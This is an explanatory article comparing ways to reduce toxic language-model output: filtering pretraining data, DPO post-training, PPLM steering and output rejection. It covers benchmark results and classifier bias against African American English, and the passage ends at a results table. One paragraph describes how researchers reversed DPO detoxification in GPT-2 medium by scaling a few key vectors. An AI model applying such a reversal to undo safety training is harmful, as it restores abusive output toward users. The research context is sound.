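# Removing toxic content from language model training data, compared with filtering or steering outputs

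## What toxic output is, where it comes from and where it can be stopped

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of writing, most of it from the web, including insults, slurs, threats and harassment, which researchers call toxic language. The model learns this language along with grammar and facts, and it can produce it later, sometimes in reply to a harmless request.

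Developers can delete, rewrite or label toxic text before training, which is called source detoxification. They can also act after training, by adjusting the model, steering its choice of words or screening its output. A comparison of these methods has to consider both how much toxic output each one prevents and how much harmless language it removes. The removal of harmless language mostly affects speakers of African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, and writing about minority groups.

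### How a model learns toxic language

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developers split the collected text, called the corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the actual next token more probable in future. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower values are better for both measures.

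Suppose the words "you are such a" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed by "darling" 96 times and "loser" 4 times. A model that gives "loser" a probability of 0.04 and "darling" the rest has an average loss of 0.96 × 0.041 + 0.04 × 3.219 = 0.168. Lowering the probability of "loser" to 0.01 increases the average loss to 0.194, because the loss on each of the four insults rises to 4.605. Raising the probability to 0.10 also increases the average loss, to 0.193. The loss is lowest at 0.04, the frequency with which "loser" follows these words in the corpus, so training pushes the model towards that probability.

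When the model writes, it draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so about 4% of its continuations will be "loser". The loss doesn't measure whether a word is cruel. In practice, few phrases recur often enough for a model to copy their frequency, so it generalises from similar passages. The share of insults therefore depends on the context, and is higher in a forum quarrel than in a recipe. With repeated use, even a small share is likely to produce an insult eventually. Someone who draws 25 continuations, each with a 4% chance of an insult, has a 1 − 0.96²⁵ = 64% chance of getting at least one.

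### Four places to intervene

The earliest place is the data. The developer bears the cost before training, once per corpus, and has five main tools.

- An address list excludes whole websites or forums. OpenAI, for instance, kept a set of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities out of the training text of GPT-2, its 2019 model.
- A word list removes every document that contains any banned word, whatever the word is doing there; the makers of the web corpus C4 used one. It is cheap to run.
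- A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely people are to judge a text toxic. The developer picks a threshold and drops whatever scores above it.
- Rewriting passes a toxic document to another language model, which paraphrases it and tries to keep the information.
- Labelling keeps the text as it is and puts a marker in front, so that the model learns toxic and non-toxic writing as separate kinds. At the time of use, the operator puts the non-toxic marker before each prompt.

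The next stage, post-training, is any later training that adjusts a pretrained model's behaviour. One method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Post-training adds a cost for each new model, but that cost is small compared with the cost of pretraining.

Decoding-time methods change how a model's output is chosen without changing its trained weights. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), for example, uses a classifier to shift the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. This slows down every output. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), GPT-2 took 14 seconds per continuation with PPLM and 0.2 seconds without it.

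The last place to stop toxic content is in the finished output. A guardrail is a separate model that labels prompts or outputs safe or unsafe while the system is in use. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two with downloadable weights. Running a second model on every message costs the operator money and delays responses, and the guardrail blocks some harmless messages.

### How researchers measure toxicity

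All four kinds of method need a way to tell what is toxic, and for most of the past decade researchers used an existing one, Perspective API, a free scoring service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. Most studies use a narrower working definition, in which text is toxic if Perspective or a similar classifier scores it as toxic.

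The score runs from 0 to 1 and is a probability. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" a score of 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that nearly everyone finds rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of all readers miss. Gehman and colleagues accept the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which no real corpus resembles. On their account, a score of 0.8 expresses the model's confidence under that artificial split and may not match the share of readers who would object.

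Perspective is still running in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and the company offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Much past research depends on Perspective. Among 241 papers that use or study it, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered pretraining data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. They have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets so that researchers can compare later classifiers with it.

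The best-known test built on Perspective is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

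Two metrics summarise the result. Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over all prompts, of the highest score among each prompt's continuations. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose a benchmark had only two prompts. The first is an invented one, "The neighbours came round to complain, and he told them to", and 23 of its 25 continuations score below 0.4 while the other two score 0.58 and 0.72. The second prompt's highest score is 0.30. The expected maximum toxicity would be (0.72 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.51, and the toxicity probability would be 0.5, because one of the two prompts has a continuation that reaches 0.5.

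Both metrics describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they look alarming even for a model whose typical output is harmless. Gehman and colleagues read a higher expected maximum as a more toxic worst case, although a higher score strictly means only a higher probability that the text is toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts with a later version of Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues put the net fall in toxic prompts at 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers, so toxicity figures from different years are comparable only if someone has rescored the texts.

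### What the 2020 study found in GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training text, about 8 million web documents. Despite OpenAI's address list, 4.3% of them, or roughly 340,000, scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity. In an open imitation of the same corpus, the share was 2.1%. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's documents came from links shared on r/The_Donald, a community to which Reddit had restricted access. The model's behaviour was consistent with this, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.65 over 100 samples generated without a prompt.

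They then tried six ways of changing GPT-2's output. Three continued its training on about 150,000 web documents, which were either non-toxic, toxic (for comparison), or a mixture with a toxicity label in front of each document. The other three worked at decoding time. They were PPLM; vocabulary shifting, which raised the probability of tokens associated with non-toxic text; and a word filter, which set the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero.

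| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Further training, non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Further training, toxic text | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Further training, labelled text | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
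| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

PPLM did best but took 70 times as long to run. Further training on non-toxic text came second and added no running time. PPLM's lead is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. Because the method was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, on a tenth of the prompts, and the highest score in a smaller pool tends to be lower. The word filter hardly helped, since people can be abusive without using a listed word.

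The result for clean text is only indirect evidence for cleaning the source, though it is often taken as support. GPT-2 had already learned from toxic documents before the further training began, so that training was a form of post-training, and the model still produced something toxic 59% of the time when given toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining. They called for more careful selection of pretraining text, but also considered steering after pretraining crucial. Testing source cleaning directly required training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing them.

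### The case for the source, and the case against

The general argument for cleaning the data has four premises.

1. A pretrained model imitates its corpus, so less toxic text in the corpus means less toxic output.
2. The developer pays for the cleaning once, and the finished model runs no slower for it.
3. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the guardrail or the decoding-time method. A model that never learned from the toxic text has no such safeguard to switch off.
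4. Post-training suppresses toxic behaviour but leaves in place the weights that produce it.

The evidence for the last premise comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), who analysed GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal state, which distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 94% accuracy. The probe helped them find the weights responsible for toxic output. Each layer of the model contains fixed vectors that make certain words more likely when active. Whether a vector becomes active depends on how well the model's current state matches a second vector, its key. They found some vectors that promote swearwords and insults.

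Lee and colleagues then applied DPO, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic vectors had barely changed. They stayed inactive because tiny adjustments over many layers had shifted the model's state so that it no longer matched their keys. When the researchers multiplied seven of the keys by ten to undo the training, toxicity rose back to 0.458 and perplexity stayed the same.

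This is a clear demonstration, though on one small model from 2019 and with one training method. The reversal requires access to the weights, so it is a concern mainly for models that anyone can download. The third premise is also weaker than it sounds, because a user who has the weights of a model trained on cleaned data can still train it on toxic text. Cleaning might change how much work that takes, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

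One argument against filtering training data is that a model trained without toxic language may handle it badly when it appears in prompts. Users include abusive text to quote it, ask about it or have it moderated. One later experiment also found that including some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove afterwards. Standards of toxicity differ between places and change over time, and applying a new standard to the corpus requires another pretraining run, whereas an operator can rewrite a guardrail's policy in an afternoon. Finally, every filter makes mistakes, and mistakes in filtering the data are permanent because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, the model cannot learn from text the classifier wrongly removed.

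The first side's arguments about running costs and open weights are well supported. Whether the objections outweigh them depends largely on how bad the filters' mistakes are and whom they affect.

### Why classifiers flag harmless text

Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, usually paid annotators who see a short text and nothing about who wrote it. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that classifiers trained this way can rate harmless African American English (AAE) as toxic. The Perspective classifier gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing and AAE speakers understand the second as harmless.

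Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. In a widely used set of 25,000 tweets, the probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier they trained on this set wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (WAE), the label for English statistically associated with white Americans. To test whether the correlation could be explained by the AAE tweets being ruder, they had annotators, three quarters of whom were white, rate the same tweets with and without a note on the dialect. When asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, annotators gave a plain yes in 42.5% of ratings without the note and 33.1% with it. This drop suggests that at least some of the original "offensive" labels came from annotators misreading the dialect.

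Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite later work by Sap and others in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Identity mentions, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group, cause false alarms for a different reason. Abuse often names the group it targets. If most training comments that contain "gay" are attacks, a classifier lowers its loss by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity, even if every label is correct. Jigsaw's researchers reported in 2018 that an early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. More recently, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation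 services and found that the services frequently rely on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also over-flagged replies that argue against hatred and missed hatred in coded language.

Recent measurements suggest that the dialect problem also persists, though less uniformly than one might expect from the 2019 results. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets through toxic-bert, a popular open classifier. The average score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the standard English ones. However, Ghimire did not match the tweets for content and assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the gap may reflect what people were saying.

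Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided this problem by having a language model translate the same image-generation prompts into five English dialects. One open text filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 32.4% in AAE. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more toxic prompts in AAE, catching 3.1 percentage points fewer. The machine-translated prompts only approximate real speech, and developers use different filters for web text. But when Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T design on equal amounts of each variety, the gap closed, which suggests that the training examples caused it.

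Filtering a corpus with a classifier that had NSFW-T's error rates would keep 84.4% of the harmless documents in standard English and 67.6% of those in AAE. Among the harmless documents left for training, the ratio of AAE to standard English would be a fifth lower than before.

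## Three filtered copies of the C4 web corpus, compared with filtering and steering outputs

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company for AI research, tested source cleaning by training models from scratch. They also tried output rejection and PPLM on the same base model, so cleaning the data can be compared directly with acting on the output.

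### The models and the filters

The base model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a set of about 365 million web documents that had already been filtered with a list of banned words. Only 0.6% of these documents had a Perspective toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text.

Welbl and colleagues then made three filtered copies of C4 and trained a new model on each. Removing every document that scored above 0.2 left 311 million documents, or 85% of the corpus. A threshold of 0.1 left 57%, and a threshold of 0.05 left 22%, or 78 million documents. All the models had the same design and trained for 300,000 steps, which took about five days each.

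These thresholds are far below the advisable range for moderating comments, which is 0.7 to 0.9. Since only 0.6% of C4 reached 0.5, at least 96% of the documents removed at the 0.2 threshold, and at least 99% of those removed at 0.05, were more likely harmless than toxic according to their Perspective scores. The experiment therefore tested aggressive filtering, whose drawbacks may not apply to a filter that removes only clearly toxic pages.

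For output rejection, the researchers trained a separate toxicity classifier on labelled comments from news sites. They didn't use Perspective because they were also using it to evaluate the results. The system generates up to four continuations, one at a time, and returns the first that the classifier scores below 0.01. If none passes, it returns the one with the lowest score. An operator may therefore have to generate four continuations for each one returned.

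PPLM works inside the model while it is writing. A language model of this type stores numbers for every token it has processed and uses them to predict the next one. As Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Plug and Play Language Models*, PPLM alters these stored numbers before each new token:

1. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal state how toxic the text is becoming.
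2. The program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored numbers would lower this estimate fastest, and takes several steps that way. Welbl and colleagues used 15 steps per token.
3. The model recalculates its probabilities for the next token, and the program draws from them.

Without a restraint, this procedure drifts towards nonsense that satisfies the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore penalise changes that move the probabilities far from the original ones, and they blend the two sets before sampling the next token. On GPT-2, with prompts designed to provoke racist text, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary one-word prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks".

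### How much toxic output each method prevented

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts with continuations of 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping at a fixed length can cut off a word and leave a fragment such as "ass", which the classifier scores as toxic. They repeated the test with continuations of up to 100 tokens and dropped any unfinished sentence. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations per prompt.

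| Method | Toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, 20 tokens | Toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens | Non-toxic prompts, up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Output rejection | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
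| Data filter at 0.2 and rejection | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Data filter at 0.1 and rejection | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Data filter at 0.05 and rejection | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| PPLM and rejection | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| PPLM and data filter at 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| All three, data filter at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

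Stricter data filters produced less toxic models in every column. This is more direct evidence than the 2020 GPT-2 results that less toxic text in the corpus leads to less toxic output.

In the main test, output rejection alone beat the strictest data filter, which discarded 78% of the corpus, on both toxic and non-toxic prompts. With longer continuations, the strictest filter did slightly better than rejection on toxic prompts (0.24 against 0.29) and slightly worse on non-toxic ones. The two methods look about equally effective on toxic prompts, and rejection looks better on non-toxic ones, so the table does not show that filtering the training data is the best approach.

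Data filtering and rejection work best together, and a simple calculation suggests this is because rejection turns a moderate improvement in the model into a large one. Suppose that half of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic and that the rejection classifier always recognises them. The system returns a toxic text only if all four draws are toxic, a chance of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Over 25 returned continuations, the chance of at least one toxic text is still 80%. If a data filter first halved the toxic share to a quarter, the chance would fall to 0.25⁴, or 0.4%, for each returned continuation and to 9% over 25. With rejection in use, even the mildest data filter cut the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.31 to 0.16.

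PPLM did much worse than in the 2020 study, where it was the best of the six methods. The 2020 study sampled fewer continuations per prompt, which may explain part of the difference. With longer continuations, the toxicity probability was 0.35 when PPLM was added to the strictest data filter, compared with 0.24 for the filter alone. Because PPLM is slow, Welbl and colleagues tested it on a tenth of the prompts.

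They also reported a 6-fold reduction on toxic prompts and a 17-fold reduction on non-toxic ones for their best combination, relative to the best figures from 2020. These ratios are less reliable than comparisons within the table, because Perspective may have changed between the two sets of measurements. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* rescored the same published outputs of one detoxification method a few months later and found that their expected maximum toxicity had fallen from 0.33 to 0.24.

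### The source or the output

In *Scaling Language Models*, the report on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) argued that developers may do better to address many kinds of harm after pretraining. One of their reasons was that the same model can be used for several purposes. A chatbot should avoid abuse, but a translation system has to reproduce it accurately, and a model that screens text has to recognise it. Developers can fine-tune a separate version for each purpose, whereas filtering the pretraining data affects them all. They added that this claim has to be tested, since a harm that nobody manages to fix downstream stays in the model until the next pretraining run.

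Others still argue for cleaning the training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) accepts that post-training and decoding-time methods suppress toxic output, but argues that they can hardly stop a model from learning toxic knowledge from its data. The DeepMind experiment doesn't settle this, because it measured what the models wrote, not what they had learned. It does show that strict filtering leaves a good deal of toxic behaviour in place. A model whose training documents had all scored 0.05 or lower still produced at least one flagged continuation for 41% of toxic prompts. Anyone offering such a model to the public would still want to screen its output.

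Steering has also improved since 2021. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that adjusts only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model. The method makes small random changes to the embeddings, scores the resulting continuations for toxicity and uses the scores to estimate which direction lowers it. It then moves the embeddings in that direction and repeats, for about three rounds on average.

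Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large on the 1,199 hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. The 0.3% somewhat understates toxicity, because the program minimised scores from Perspective, the same classifier used to measure the result. Toxicity also fell when they measured it with a different classifier. They drew three continuations per prompt with little randomness, so their percentages are not comparable with those in the table above. The optimisation takes up to 9 seconds, compared with about one second for RAD, an earlier steering method that needs a separately trained model. At its strongest setting, RAD reduced the share to 4.6%, with a perplexity of 7.21.

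### What human raters thought

Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations from each of eight set-ups, so that they would not rely on Perspective alone. At least three annotators rated each one, judging only whether the continuation added toxicity to the prompt. The researchers deliberately included many continuations with high Perspective scores and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

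The average human rating fell roughly in line with the average Perspective score, so the methods reduced toxicity as people perceive it. The annotators often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They typically disagreed about sarcasm, neutral news reports about violence, and toxic text quoted by someone who objects to it. About 62% of annotators reported at some point that the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

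The results were different for continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. People largely agreed that the unmodified model's continuations in this group were toxic. Welbl and colleagues found that as the interventions became stronger, the group's average Perspective score stayed at around 0.85 while its average human rating dropped to nearly zero. Most of the apparently toxic outputs that remained after strong detoxification were false alarms. These false alarms included a paragraph about a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and a review of music software called "Idiot B+", which scored 0.81. With all three methods combined, though, the sample was very small, as only three continuations scored 0.75 or higher.

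Many of the flagged continuations mentioned a minority group. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. For the model with the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. The share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

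The share of flagged continuations with the word "gay" probably rose to 30.2% because the filter removed much of the real abuse, so the classifier's own errors made up a larger part of what was left. The rise does not mean that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often or more harshly. For example, if the unmodified model had 1,000 flagged continuations, 41 of them with the word "gay", and filtering the data removed 864 of the others and none of the 41, the share would rise to 30% with no new mentions.

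This makes the lowest figures in the table harder to interpret. The difference between toxicity probabilities of 0.13 and 0.08 may be mostly false alarms. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score at that point may only be teaching the model to avoid mentioning certain groups.

### What filtering did to the models

The strictest filter made the model worse at predicting text in general. Welbl and colleagues measured the models' loss on held-out C4 documents, sorted by Perspective score. They also tested the models on LAMBADA, where predicting the last word of a passage requires understanding the whole passage. For comparison, they trained a model less than a third of the size on unfiltered C4.

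| Model | Loss, score below 0.1 | Loss, 0.1 to 0.5 | Loss, 0.5 or higher | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Data filter at 0.2 | 2.33 | 2.49 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Data filter at 0.1 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

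With the 0.05 filter, the loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic, from 2.62 to 3.52. The 34% rise means that the model gives the correct next token, on (geometric) average, about 41% of the probability it had before. The rise on toxic text is partly intended, since a model that gives insults a low probability will write fewer of them. The 7% rise on harmless text has no benefit, and neither does most of the fall in LAMBADA accuracy, which left the filtered model less accurate than the one with 417 million parameters.

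Human raters noticed little of this. They rated the continuations from all the set-ups about equally grammatical and comprehensible, and the scores for consistency with the prompt were within four percentage points of the unmodified model's.

The mildest filter offered a far better tradeoff. It raised loss on the least toxic documents by 0.03 and lowered the LAMBADA score by 1.6 points, while reducing the toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.63. A developer who combined it with output rejection would get most of the available reduction in toxicity with a small part of the decline in performance.

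Filtering also made the model somewhat worse at recognising toxicity. PPLM's classifier works on the model's internal state, so its accuracy depends on what the model has learned about toxic language. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of texts it flags that are toxic, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) later found the same trade-off in other models, which generated less toxicity after filtering but were also worse at identifying it. The drop is modest, but it affects methods that rely on a model's own ability to recognise toxicity to keep its output clean.

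### Dialects and minority groups

Perspective was more likely to flag AAE than white-aligned English (WAE), as earlier work on classifier bias would suggest. Welbl and colleagues scored 10,000 tweets in each, and 27.9% of the AAE tweets scored above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the WAE tweets. A filter that uses these scores with a threshold as low as 0.05 is likely to remove a large share of the AAE in a corpus.

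The unmodified model was already worse at predicting AAE, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for WAE. AAE is scarce in C4, which probably explains much of the gap. All three filters raised the loss on both varieties, but more on AAE. Xu and colleagues had reported the same pattern for other detoxification methods earlier that year. A larger model would be unlikely to remove the original gap, because Rae and colleagues found that predictions improved at about the same rate for both varieties as models grew to 280 billion parameters.

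For text about minority groups, the researchers used sentences from Wikipedia, which are seldom abusive. The unmodified model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss was higher for the sentences about women. The loss also rose more for sentences about Hispanic, Asian and African Americans than for those about European Americans. It rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted best. Filtering therefore introduced disparities that the original model either lacked or had in the opposite direction.

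But data filtering also reduced toxic replies to AAE speakers. Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts and compared the unmodified model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. The toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.72 to 0.22 for AAE prompts and from 0.59 to 0.14 for WAE prompts, which suggests that AAE speakers would still meet more toxicity. Human raters found no such gap. They judged 11% of the unmodified model's continuations of AAE prompts toxic and 2% of the filtered model's, compared with 10% and 4% for WAE prompts.

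If the human ratings are accurate, toxicity therefore fell at least as much for AAE prompts as for WAE prompts. The standard errors are between 2 and 4 percentage points, with only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so the remaining difference between the dialects could easily be chance. These ratings are compatible with the loss figures, because a model can produce less toxic continuations of AAE prompts and still be worse at predicting, and perhaps at understanding, AAE text.

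### How a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

Welbl and colleagues proved that output rejection can be unfair even if the same comparison shows almost no rise in loss for any group.

They considered a simple form of rejection sampling. The program draws a text from the model and accepts it if the classifier passes it. If the classifier flags it, the program still accepts it with a small probability ε, and otherwise draws again. Without ε, the program might never stop.

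Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x. With rejection, the probability becomes

p(x) · c(x) / Z

where c(x) is the chance that the program accepts x, which is either 1 or ε, and Z is the average chance of acceptance over everything the model writes. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make the result smaller. Since c(x) is never less than ε, the new probability is at least ε · p(x). The loss per token is the negative logarithm of the text's probability divided by its number of tokens, n. It follows that rejection can raise the loss per token by at most

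−ln(ε) / n

For a text of 20 tokens and an ε of 0.01, the penalty per token is 4.605 / 20, or 0.23. For a text of 400 tokens, it is about 0.012. The penalty applies once per document, so it is smaller per token in longer documents.

The bound holds for any classifier, even an absurdly biased one. Suppose a classifier flags every text about a female actor, and 10% of a model's texts are about female actors. With an ε of 0.01, the program would accept only one in a hundred of these texts, and their share of the output would fall to about 0.1%. Yet the loss on 400-token texts about female actors would rise by only about 0.011 per token, a smaller increase than the mildest data filter causes on ordinary text.

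For a version of rejection that keeps the best of four draws, the researchers calculated upper limits on how much the loss would rise for each group in the Wikipedia sentences. The limits ranged from 0.09 to 0.13. Because these are upper limits and the actual increases could differ more between groups, the small, similar numbers are not evidence that rejection treats the groups equally.

The same caution applies to data filtering. Suppose a model reproduces its corpus perfectly, and someone applies rejection to its outputs and trains a second model on the accepted texts. The second model would learn from a filtered corpus and have the same bias and the same small rise in loss as the system with rejection. A large difference in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, as in the results for AAE, but a small difference doesn't rule out bias. Researchers would also have to examine how often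 the model writes about each group and what it writes.

### The control that is missing

The strictest filter removed the documents with higher toxicity scores and left only 22% of C4. Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on a random 22% of the corpus, so they could not separate the effect of filtering by toxicity from the effect of training on less data.

Corpus size alone seems to explain little of the damage. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises a small dataset instead of learning from it. This is plausible because every model processed about 77 million sequences, with 256 in each of 300,000 steps. If a sequence held roughly one document, the 78 million documents in the smallest corpus were enough to train a model with hardly any repetition.

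The 417-million-parameter model is worse than the base model for a reason unrelated to toxicity, and its loss is 0.25 higher on the least toxic documents and 0.29 higher on the most toxic. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic documents and 0.90 on the most toxic. A general shortage of data would probably have raised the loss more evenly. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to the unequal effects on dialects and groups.

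The 7% rise on the least toxic text and the fall on LAMBADA are harder to explain. They could come from having less training text or a narrower range of it, since a filter at 0.05 removes many harmless documents that share words or subjects with toxic ones. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which often contain quarrels, swearing and death, and a strict filter may remove much of this kind of writing.

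Without that control, we also can't rule out that some of the strictest filter's success on toxic prompts came from weakening the model. Rae and colleagues found that smaller, weaker models respond to toxic prompts with less toxicity than larger ones, apparently because they follow the prompt's tone less closely. This effect is unlikely to explain most of the success, because the mildest filter barely weakened the model and still lowered the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.63.

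### Filtering with a language model's own predictions

Much of the harm to minority text in this experiment came from Perspective's errors, so choosing documents differently might avoid it. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues tried another method at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021). They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text, including C4. They then wrote trigger phrases, which were short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Black people are inferior to white people."

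For each document, the program takes an excerpt from the beginning, appends a trigger phrase and uses the model to calculate how probable the phrase is in that position. A racist statement, for example, is more probable after an excerpt from a racist essay than after one from a recipe. The program removes the document if any trigger phrase has a log-likelihood above −4.0. This threshold and a list of banned words together removed 3.7% of the corpus.

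The method needs no toxicity labels, which means that it cannot inherit the mistakes of annotators who misread a dialect. It isn't very precise, however. Eleven of the company's staff labelled samples of the documents with high and low likelihoods:

| Label | Documents proposed for removal | Documents proposed for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.43% | 0.66% |
| Explains or argues against harmful views | 5.86% | 0.80% |
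| Harmless | 83.16% | 92.66% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.55% | 5.88% |

The method does find harmful documents, which were 14 times as common among those proposed for removal. But it would also discard almost nine harmless documents for each harmful one, and it singles out text that discusses or opposes racism. The filter seems to respond to political subject matter as much as to hostility. With the phrase "Antifa is anti-American", the documents above the threshold included partisan rants, but also a sceptical comment about a flu outbreak and a newspaper's rules requiring civil comments.

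Ngo and colleagues trained models with 355 million parameters on the different versions of the corpus and measured the maximum toxicity of their output with Perspective.

| Training data | LAMBADA accuracy | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67.99% | 0.93 |
| Word list only | 62.19% | 0.88 |
| Word list and all trigger phrases | 67.54% | 0.78 |
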